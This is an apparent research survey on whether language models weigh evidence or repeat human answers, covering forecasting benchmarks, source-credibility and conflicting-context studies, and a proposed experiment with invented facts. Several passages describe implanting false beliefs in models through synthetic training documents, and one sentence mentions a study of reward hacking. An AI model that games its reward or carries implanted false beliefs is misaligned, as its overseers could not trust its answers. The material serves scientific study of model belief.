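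### Passages of varying quality

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with a passage of text, and asked them to answer and say how confident they were. The models couldn't search, and they evidently didn't write out their reasoning. GPT-4o got only 24% of the school mathematics problems right without a passage, whereas it solves nearly all such problems when it can write out the steps. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

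| Passage | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Sound explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the sound explanation | 94.8% | 82% |
| Sound explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| Explanation for a different question | 86.1% | 70% |
| Explanation with every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 87.5% | 67.5% |

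An explanation for a different question, though irrelevant to the answer, lowered the models' confidence about as much as a passage full of false statements did. Passages from an entirely different field had less effect.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models respond properly to supporting evidence but not to contrary evidence. The first claim is weaker than it sounds because a sound explanation usually states the answer, which the model can copy. The second claim also has a problem, because the confidence figures refer to whatever answer the model gave, and that answer can change. If a false passage convinces a model that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, high confidence in "chloroplasts" is consistent with the passage.

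Kim and colleagues also wrote stronger and weaker versions of passages that all contained the correct answer. The models stated higher confidence when the passage cited a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment rather than an eyewitness. Accuracy also rose with the experiments, but it fell with the reputable sources, where the models seem to have become more confident without making better use of the text. Confidence measured by the probabilities of the answer's tokens didn't increase with the strength of the evidence.

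### Judging a hypothesis from related experiments

A harder test leaves the answer out of the prompt. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built one from three public collections of biological data in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A typical hypothesis is that a given drug makes a particular gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The model gets up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of the same drug in other cells, but never the result of the experiment that tests the hypothesis. It then gives the probability that this experiment supports the hypothesis.

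The researchers, most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, scored these probabilities with the Brier score. If $p_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ is 1 when the hypothesis has support and 0 otherwise, the score over $N$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reasoned at length over the prompt, but neither did significantly better than 0.25. They still ranked the hypotheses quite well, giving a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively.

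The poor Brier scores partly reflect the design of the test. Igoe and colleagues balanced their data so that half the hypotheses had support, while the models gave probabilities that were generally too low. Supported and unsupported hypotheses aren't evenly balanced in the original data, so a model that wasn't told about the balancing had little reason to start at 50%. Telling the models to start at 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made their rankings worse.

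Changes in the forecasts are more informative, because they don't depend on where the model started. Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and measured how far each one moved the model's log-odds:

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

By Bayes' rule, $w_k$ should equal the logarithm of the result's Bayes factor. On average, all the models raised their odds after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones, and hardly changed them after inconclusive ones. But all of them overreacted. When Alibaba's Qwen3 answered immediately, its changes were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale, so when its odds rose tenfold, they should have risen only by a factor of about 1.35. The two frontier models overreacted less.

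The models also differed from biologists about which results matter. All of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries across the whole genome than to measurements of specific genes.

Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of Qwen3 on the outcomes of 32,000 hypotheses in each field. One version, which outputs a single number instead of text, ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. The other two state the probability in text, and the researchers rewarded them for good Brier scores. One reasons first, and the other answers immediately. The one that answers immediately was the only model whose changes were about the right size. Before this training, Qwen3 did better when it reasoned first, but afterwards the version that answered immediately did slightly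 better.

This is the closest anyone has come to the trained intuition that Evans described, though the training used the outcomes of experiments instead of a model's own written evaluations. A model trained on two fields and tested on the third still gave probabilities of a sensible size, but it lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. The experiments are public, so the models may have read about some of them, but memory of the outcomes wouldn't explain why their forecasts improved as more results appeared in the prompt.

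### Which sources a model believes

Evidence in ordinary text comes with signs of how much to trust it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave early chatbots two web passages with conflicting answers to a question such as whether aspartame causes cancer. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, using only those passages. Their answers depended most on how closely a passage matched the wording and topic of the question. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question made a passage noticeably more persuasive, while adding scientific references had no effect or made it less persuasive.

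More recent models do respond to the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, and each was attributed to an invented source. Again the models answered immediately and couldn't search. They generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. Slocum and colleagues found that the institutions named in training documents hardly mattered, so a source's name may have more effect in a prompt than in training.

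Repetition had a larger effect than any of this. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's. The second copy changed the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average, although it came from the same user and therefore had a Bayes factor of 1. Naming two different users above a single table, which is at least slightly stronger evidence than naming one, changed them by only about 6 points. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to make them prefer the government's table again. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model by training it to give the same answer with and without the extra copy.

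Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to measure these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which source was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Wan and colleagues had also found little relation between the passages models followed and the ones they rated as convincing.

### Reaching the conclusions of medical reviews

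To write a systematic review, experts collect the trials of a treatment and judge what they show together. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the trials behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit whose reviews doctors widely respect. For each of 284 questions, a model had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. It explained its reasoning before answering and couldn't search.

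The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62% of the time, and models trained to reason generally did no better. All the models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. For example, if two small, badly run trials both report fewer infections, a reviewer may conclude that nobody knows whether the treatment works. The models tended to accept the reported result. Asking the models to assess each study's design didn't change this.

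DeepSeek V3 got 92% of the questions right when every trial, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, but 41% when none did. These figures are partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 itself decide which answer each trial supported. Still, the pattern fits a model that counts the conclusions of the studies it reads, much as a model counts documents in the voting picture.

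The reviews are public, so a model might have remembered their conclusions, which makes its failures stronger evidence than its successes. The models tested are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with those of late 2026. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, have since used language models to grade 4,347 papers on features such as statistical power and selective reporting, with each grade linked to a passage in the paper or its trial registration. So models can go through the steps of checking a study when a system requires it, but they may not then draw more cautious conclusions.

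### When the prompt contradicts a stored answer

In most of these tests the model had no firm answer, but *ClashEval* (2024) gave models documents that conflicted with what they had answered from memory. When only the answer from memory was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time, so they could distinguish good documents from bad ones to some degree. Neither model was trained to reason before answering.

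Other studies of this conflict have had very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) lists a 2021 study in which models kept their stored answer 47% of the time and a 2024 study in which they followed the prompt 96% of the time. The first study only swapped a name in an existing text, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The quality of the text apparently explains the difference. Newer models are still vulnerable, as in another study the paper cites, where GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about stored facts fell from 89% to 34% when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction.

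*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the more changeable a fact was, the harder it was to persuade a model with a passage in the prompt. One might expect models to accept new information most readily about facts that change, such as who holds an office. Changeability also predicted a model's behaviour better than how well known the fact was.

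Most of these experiments set one human answer against another. A document that gives a different date for a battle contains no direct evidence about the battle, so a model that follows it is only switching from one report to another. *MemoReason* (2026) comes closer to testing reasoning. It replaces the familiar names in a document with invented ones and leaves the structure, the question and the steps to the answer unchanged. If a model does worse with the invented names, it had been relying on memory.

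### Forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. The best systems in these tournaments both reason in writing and search the web. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes one from the company FutureSearch. Asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system sent out three subagents, read 16 websites within two minutes, and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. It cited fifty years of failed vaccines, the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, and the small drop in some colds even during lockdowns. If these reasons did determine its answer, the system used published evidence to estimate a probability that probably nobody had published.

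Such systems have improved quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, cautions that these contests are more like exhibitions than strict comparisons. It attributes the systems' success mainly to the amount of research they can do, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical rates.

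ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites results from 2024 in which superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best models between 0.122 and 0.136 (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Superforecasters still had the highest score, 69.3 on a scale where higher is better, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod's own model scored 67.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

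Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point is a fair one. By the institute's own account, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the people and the latest models hadn't answered a single question in common, and it has to adjust the scores for difficulty. A lot depends on this adjustment. If a share $b$ of the events happen, a forecaster who gives the probability $b$ every time has an expected Brier score of

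$$b(1-b)^2 + (1-b)b^2 = b(1-b)$$

A forecaster who always gives the base rate as the probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten happens. The second score is better than the superforecasters' 0.096, but getting it takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate.

Copying is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether models weigh evidence. By design, about half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a human estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the prices they had received along with the questions. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price and none did reliably better, so an entrant could have got near the top by copying the price. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that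 some entrants do look up live prices.

The other questions come from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts. They are the better test because there is usually no published probability to copy. Profits on prediction markets are also relevant, since a system that only copied prices would have no basis for trading. The *Hindustan Times* article mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But people who lose money rarely make the news, and some of the gains may come from reading announcements faster than other traders.

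Conditional forecasts may be harder. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on questions such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. To answer, a model must work out how its forecast would change if one fact were different, and fewer people have published forecasts of this kind.

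### How answers leak into forecasts

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test systems on questions whose outcomes they already know, and try to hide everything published after the question's date. Information can still leak if the model's training text is newer than the developer thinks, or if a search for old articles returns a page that somebody updated later. Even the list of search results can reveal the answer if it includes a page that would exist only if the event had happened.

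*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims that its system is indistinguishable from superforecasters, but its benchmark included questions from an earlier study, many of which had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of parity based on resolved questions, and notes that many of the papers admit that answers leaked to the model. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this risk by asking only about future events.

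A developer can also test a model without a search tool, using only events that happened after its training ended. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) selected market questions that resolved after every tested model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5, the best-known model tested, had a Brier score of 0.227. The paper compares this with scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters, but those come from different questions, so the comparison means little.

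### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments offer outcomes that depend less on the news. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, which consists of pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One is the original, and in the other an expert has changed the results so that they are still plausible, for example by having a brain region become less active instead of more. The models neither reasoned in writing nor searched. The researchers simply calculated each abstract's perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

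$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Luo and colleagues counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models chose the original abstract 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists 63%. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Accuracy fell a good deal when the models saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

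This is good evidence that models can draw on more than stored answers in a single reading of a text, with no chain of thought. It doesn't show that they would have predicted the result from scratch. The original researchers wrote their introduction with the result in mind, and the wording may hint at it. The models may also have picked the result more typical of the field, which is a kind of base rate.

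In the same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of social science experiments. They had it answer surveys as if it were a participant, then compared the effects in its answers with those in 70 real experiments. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended. However, people write a great deal about their opinions, so a model has plenty of similar cases to draw on.

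The results of AI research have been harder to predict. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked language models which of two research ideas would work better. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, did no better than chance, even when given related papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on past results chose correctly 77% of the time, and about 64% of the time for unpublished ideas. As in Igoe and colleagues' study, training on outcomes improved the predictions.

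### Models whose training text ends in the past

If a model were trained only on text written before 1914, researchers could ask it about a century of discoveries that its training data doesn't cover. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to pretend it lives in the past didn't produce convincing historical text, and concluded that only training on old text guarantees that a model is free of later ideas. The paper's own model, GPT-1914, was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, but it is about the size of GPT-2 and not very coherent.

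A collection of old text can still contain later information, for example in a modern preface or a text that a catalogue misdates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this by measuring how predictable descriptions of 2,344 historical events are to the model. The descriptions start to become less predictable around the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, shows why this doesn't prove that no later information got in. Historical annals also became less predictable to that model after 1840, relative to a modern model, but the same was true of other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the annals.

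Researchers working on these models have mostly checked whether the training cutoff holds, and have done little to test whether the models can anticipate discoveries. The two aims conflict because a correct answer about a later event can count as a failure. *A Language Model from 1913* treats such an answer as a sign of leakage, which is sensible for a battle or an election. But a model that had worked out a later discovery from the evidence of its time would fail the same check. To distinguish reasoning from leakage, researchers would have to see whether the model can derive the discovery from observations it had read, and a small model that can barely sustain an argument won't be able to do that.

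### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics has many questions with no known answer, and a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presented 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them as especially difficult and interesting. Models had up to 72 hours and $300 of computing for each problem, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They could reason at length, run programs and use an offline collection of mathematics papers, but had no internet access.

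GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. It proved one statement in 16 hours and refuted the other with a counterexample in 15. Epoch AI got it to solve three more in further attempts with larger budgets and other set-ups. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, counting all attempts. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved a total of 17, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

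None of the tested models can have learned these solutions in training, since the latest training cutoff among them was June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's answers also rest on first-order evidence, because Lean checks every step of a proof. However, these results only concern extended reasoning. Nobody asked GPT-6 Astra to judge immediately whether the statements were true, and it would have received no credit for a guess without a proof.

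## Which experiments would separate repeating from weighing?

Accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats human answers from one that weighs evidence when both make the same number of mistakes. If people answer 95 of 100 factual questions correctly, a model that repeats their answers perfectly will score 95, and so will a model that weighs the evidence on every question but misjudges it five times.

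Questions that people get wrong would be more informative, but they're hard to use. If someone already knows that the popular answer is wrong, as with TruthfulQA, a model can repeat the correction. If nobody knows, researchers can't grade the model's answer.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tries to avoid this problem while using real facts. It gives a model examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "the Renaissance began in Japan", and then tests it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly. The models' ability to tell truth from plausibility rose and fell during pretraining instead of steadily improving. But one of the surprising truths, that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, is popular on quiz sites, so a model could get it right by repeating them.

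Researchers need to vary the evidence and the human answers separately, keeping one fixed while they change the other. Asking about events after the training data ends only removes the human answers. If researchers invent the facts, they can control both the evidence and the human answers.

### What each explanation predicts

A model that copies gives the answer from the one text that best matches the question. A model that votes tallies the answers in all the relevant documents, and a model that weighs sources does the same but gives more weight to sources with a good record. The table compares what these three models and a model that weighs only first-order evidence would do if researchers changed one thing.

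| Change | Copying | Voting | Weighing sources | Weighing first-order evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the observations | No change | No change | No change | Answer follows the observations |
| Reverse the answer in the best-matching text | Answer reverses | Small shift | Shift depends on the text's source | No change |
| Add more documents from an unreliable source | No change | Shift towards their answer | Little change | No change |
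| Attribute an answer to a more reliable source | No change | No change | Shift towards that answer | No change |
| Remove every stated answer | Guess | Guess | Guess | Answer follows the observations |

Real models probably mix these, so an experiment should measure how much each factor changes the answer.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested the effect of a source's reliability on its own, though only in the prompt. It kept the question, the source and the wrong answer the same and changed only the source's stated past accuracy. Models followed sources more often when they were described as more accurate. In a separate comparison of sources, models were particularly likely to accept a claim presented as the official result of a lookup tool.

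### Crossing assertions with observations

The following experiment would vary the stated answers and the observations independently. All its details and numbers are hypothetical.

1. Make up several hundred claims, each with two possible answers. For example, Tarrow fever, a disease in a fictional valley, comes either from well water (A) or from mites in stored hay (B).
2. Write documents that assert A or B without giving reasons, such as entries in a travel guide or a school textbook.
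3. Write separate documents that report observations without stating a conclusion. A parish clerk might note that 6 of the 10 households that used the well and kept no hay had a case of the fever, compared with 4 of the 10 that kept hay and drank rainwater. To favour B, exchange the 6 and the 4.
4. Train four copies of a model, so that each claim appears with a different combination of assertions and observations in each copy.
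5. Ask each copy for an immediate answer and record the probability it gives to A. Swap the order of the two options in half of the questions.

Suppose the average probabilities of A are as follows.

| | Observations favour A | Observations favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions favour A | 95% | 85% |
| Assertions favour B | 15% | 5% |

To compare the two effects, convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit

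$$\log \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)} = \beta_0 + \beta_s s + \beta_o o$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the assertions favour A and $-1$ if they favour B, and $o$ is the same for the observations. The log-odds are 2.94, 1.73, −1.73 and −2.94, which gives

$$\beta_s = \frac{2.94 + 1.73 + 1.73 + 2.94}{4} \approx 2.34, \qquad \beta_o = \frac{2.94 - 1.73 - 1.73 + 2.94}{4} \approx 0.60$$

and $\beta_0 = 0$, so the model has no general preference for A. Observations account for $0.60/(0.60 + 2.34)$, or about a fifth, of the total effect. Reversing them changes the odds of A by a factor of about 3.4, while reversing the assertions changes the odds by a factor of about 108.

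Under the counterfactual definition, this model weighs evidence. But it always gives the asserted answer the higher probability, so researchers who recorded only its preferred answer would see it repeat the assertions and would miss the effect of the observations.

The figure of a fifth also depends on how strong the observations are, so it needs a standard of comparison. Suppose the training text explains that the true cause makes 60% of exposed households ill, and that 30% of other households fall ill anyway. If $d$ is the number of sick households in the well group minus the number in the hay group, the observations are

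$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{d} \left(\frac{0.7}{0.4}\right)^{d} = 3.5^{d}$$

times as likely under A as under B. In the example $d$ is 2, so the clerk's figures are about 12 times as likely if the fever comes from the well. By Bayes' rule, $\beta_o$ should be $\log 12.25 \approx 2.5$. The model's 0.60 is about a quarter of that.

The experiment needs hundreds of claims to detect effects of this size. With 100 claims in each combination and one yes-or-no answer per claim, the 95% margin of error on $\beta_o$ would be about 0.37. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.60, but an effect of 0.2 could easily be missed.

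### Changing the experiment

A version without any assertions would show whether the model can draw the conclusion from the observations. If its answers follow the observations here but not in the full experiment, the model can use the observations, but the assertions override them. If the model stays at 50%, a low $\beta_o$ in the full experiment doesn't show that it defers to human answers, because it may be unable to use observations from its training text.

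Researchers could also add more copies of an assertion. If 100 documents assert A and 50 assert B, a pure vote gives log-odds of $\log(100/50)$ for A, and doubling the documents for A adds 0.69. A model that weighs sources should respond to 100 new documents by different writers but hardly respond to exact copies of the old ones. Schuster and colleagues tested this distinction on a small scale, with prompts containing either tables from two different social media users or the same user's table twice.

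Stronger observations should have a larger effect. With a difference of 4 sick households instead of 2, the ideal $\beta_o$ doubles to about 5. A model whose answer depends only on which cause the clerk's report seems to favour would respond equally to both differences.

Some reports should also contain impossible figures, such as 14 sick households out of 10. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that adding a sound method and statistics to a claim in the prompt moved its source from least to most influential. Impossible statistics had almost the same effect. The models usually identified such figures as impossible when given the claim alone, but questioned them far less often when the prompt contained four sources. If impossible figures in the clerk's report sway a model almost as much as sound ones, the model is reacting to the appearance of evidence.

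*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes prompts that could provide another way to measure the weight of evidence. A model predicts the next toss of a coin and then sees 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes. Suppose one model has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses and another has seen 30 in 40. Both should put the chance of heads at about 75%. After 8 new tosses with only 2 heads, the totals become 5 heads in 12 tosses and 32 in 48, so the estimates should fall to about 42% and 67%. A model that had stored only "75%" couldn't distinguish between the two cases.

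Evans's view predicts that $\beta_o$ will rise if the model is allowed to reason in writing before it answers. A rise in $\beta_o$ relative to $\beta_s$ would support this view, provided that meaningless filler of the same length didn't have the same effect. Better accuracy alone wouldn't be enough to confirm the prediction, because Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, and better recall could strengthen the effect of the assertions as much as that of the observations.

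Finally, researchers could put the observations in the prompt and leave the assertions in the training text. The model then wouldn't have to recall the clerk's figures, so the result would mainly reflect how it judges them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) used a similar arrangement in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but not on any of their conversations. GPT-4o could then correctly infer at least one chatbot's name from examples of its typical responses.

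However, results from prompts may not hold for training. Slocum and colleagues also had Claude write 20 system prompts for each of their false claims and used the most convincing one. Models with these prompts applied the claims in practical tasks, much as the trained models did. But when asked to answer from common sense and first principles, they gave up the claims far more readily than the trained models. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept facts listed in the prompt. Under pressure, even these models held on to the facts less firmly than models trained on the facts directly.

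### The closest existing studies

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on a model's training text. Slocum and colleagues came closest when they studied what makes false documents effective. They started with poor documents, some with placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Models accepted the false claim more when the documents supported it more directly and consistently. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. This suggests that plain assertion strongly affects what models accept. But the documents mixed the claim with background, supporting arguments and consequences, so we can't tell from this study how much the assertions contributed alone.

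*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) separates the two kinds of text properly, but for grammar rather than facts. Sentences that directly demonstrate a grammatical rule play roughly the role of assertions. The researchers filtered these out and used influence functions to find the 60,000 remaining sentences that mattered most for each rule. Accuracy fell more when they retrained the models without these sentences than when they retrained them without an equally large random group, for all 15 grammatical phenomena and all five models. So a model can learn a rule partly from text that doesn't directly demonstrate it. This may not carry over to factual questions, because nearly every sentence exercises a model's grammar but very few depend on a particular fact, such as what causes a disease.

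*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with a similar two-by-two design, but it varies only the prompt. The experiment combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, using about 55,000 prompts for each combination. Each citation gives an author, a venue and a year but no observations, so the experiment tests how models respond to signs of authority.

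### What could distort the result

Training on invented facts leaves traces that ordinary learning may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that researchers could tell from a model's internal vectors what it had been trained on, including false claims from 40,000 documents. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced these traces, but also affected how far the model accepted the claims.

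Slocum and colleagues looked for such differences with probes. An ordinary probe for truth mostly classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference, identified most of them as false, except the most plausible ones. But this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the stricter probe partly relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed, and invented documents contain unusually many words that express surprise.

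Models may also find invented names harder to reason about, as Balesni and colleagues found with chains of two invented facts. The version without assertions would reveal this problem. Using real places or substances where possible might reduce it, but then the model could already have read something relevant. Even an invented name may appear in the training text. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers built fictional drug and disease names from the letter patterns of real ones. They removed any that matched medical databases or word lists, but couldn't guarantee that the rest were absent from the training text.

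Documents written for an experiment may also affect a model differently from a large, mixed body of text. Models have accepted false claims even when every document included a notice that the claims were false. A commenter on the forum post *Negation neglect* concludes that this kind of training works for somewhat surprising reasons and may therefore be less reliable in future. Scattering the documents through pretraining from the start would make the experiment stronger, but it would cost much more.

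Word association can also lead a model to the conclusion. A report that mentions the well ten times could make "well water" a more likely answer whatever its figures are. Swapping the 6 and the 4 avoids this, because both versions of the report contain the same words. The model might still connect the larger number with the cause, so half of the reports should give the number of households that stayed healthy, where a larger number is evidence against a cause. Anthropic took a related precaution in a study of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. This let the researchers separate the effect of the documents' factual claims from the effect of exposure to words about reward hacking.

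A model may also reason when it is supposed to answer immediately. Telling it not to is a weak safeguard, especially if the developer hides the model's reasoning from users. With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities of the first token before the model has written anything. The model could still reason inside the network, but the experiment is partly meant to detect that.

Training four copies of a leading model would be expensive, so researchers would probably use small ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that size can change the pattern of results as well as its strength. After training on a false claim, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model left those beliefs alone more reliably but didn't always adjust the related ones. The experiment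 should therefore include unrelated control questions and at least three or four sizes of model. If $\beta_o$ rose steadily with size, a low value in a small model would be little evidence of a low value in the largest ones.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Researchers can test a model without retraining it by changing a familiar problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary arithmetic but 62 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two left over. A model that understands addition should be able to solve the problem in both bases.

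GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. To check that a model understood the new rule, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did badly on the task itself. It also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Providing up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered arithmetic but didn't close it.

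The logic task is the most relevant to factual questions. The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from premises, which doesn't depend on whether the statements are true. Yet they were right more often when they considered the premises true, and when their opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. In these cases they seem to have partly ignored the premises and relied on what they already believed.

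These models are over three years old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Wu and colleagues also discuss limits of the method. An altered task may be harder in itself. For example, a model asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key might first recall the note in the usual key and then have to convert it. The altered version may also appear somewhere in the training text, in which case the test would underestimate how much the model relies on memory.

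The same idea could work for scientific evidence. In the 1850s, John Snow compared cholera deaths among the customers of two London water companies and found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Researchers could swap the two figures and ask a model for an immediate answer about which company's water was more likely to be spreading cholera. A model that still named Southwark and Vauxhall would be repeating the famous conclusion. The question would have to tell the model to use only the given figures, because a model that knows the history could otherwise be right to reject them. A second version with invented company names would show whether the model can read such a table when it has no remembered answer to repeat.

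### Interventions inside the network

Altered tasks show whether an answer depends on the evidence, but not how. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) studies how, using prompts where two sources disagree about a fact and one is marked as primary. The researchers separately weakened each source's effect inside the network. Weakening the primary source's effect made the model favor that source's answer less, while weakening the other source's effect could make the model favor the primary source's answer more. In the Tarrow experiment, researchers could do the same with an assertion and the clerk's report if both were in the prompt.

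If the training text contained both the human answer and the evidence, researchers would have to compare copies of the model trained on different text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does something similar with invented biographies. The researchers moved internal vectors between a model trained on contradictory biographies and one trained on consistent ones. To check that the results didn't come from the models seeing different facts, they also rebuilt the consistent set from facts in the contradictory one, and the results hardly changed.

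Researchers could use two copies of the Tarrow model that differ only in whether the observations favoured A or B. While both answered the same question, the researchers could move the vectors at one layer from one copy to the other. If this changed the answer, the observations had already affected the computation by that layer. An effect in early layers would suggest that the model had stored a conclusion during training. An effect only in later layers could mean that the model worked out the answer when asked, or that it recalled a stored conclusion late.

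### Removing memorised text from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a model without damaging its reasoning. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each with a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in all the others. Averaged over the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A mechanism that has a curvature of 1 for every passage also has an average of 1. Directions with a low average curvature are therefore more likely to hold memorised text.

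The researchers wrote each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Here $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's inputs and $u_i$ is a direction in the gradients at its outputs. $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measure the typical size of the inputs and gradients in these directions, and a component's average curvature is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The table shows how much of its original performance the model retained.

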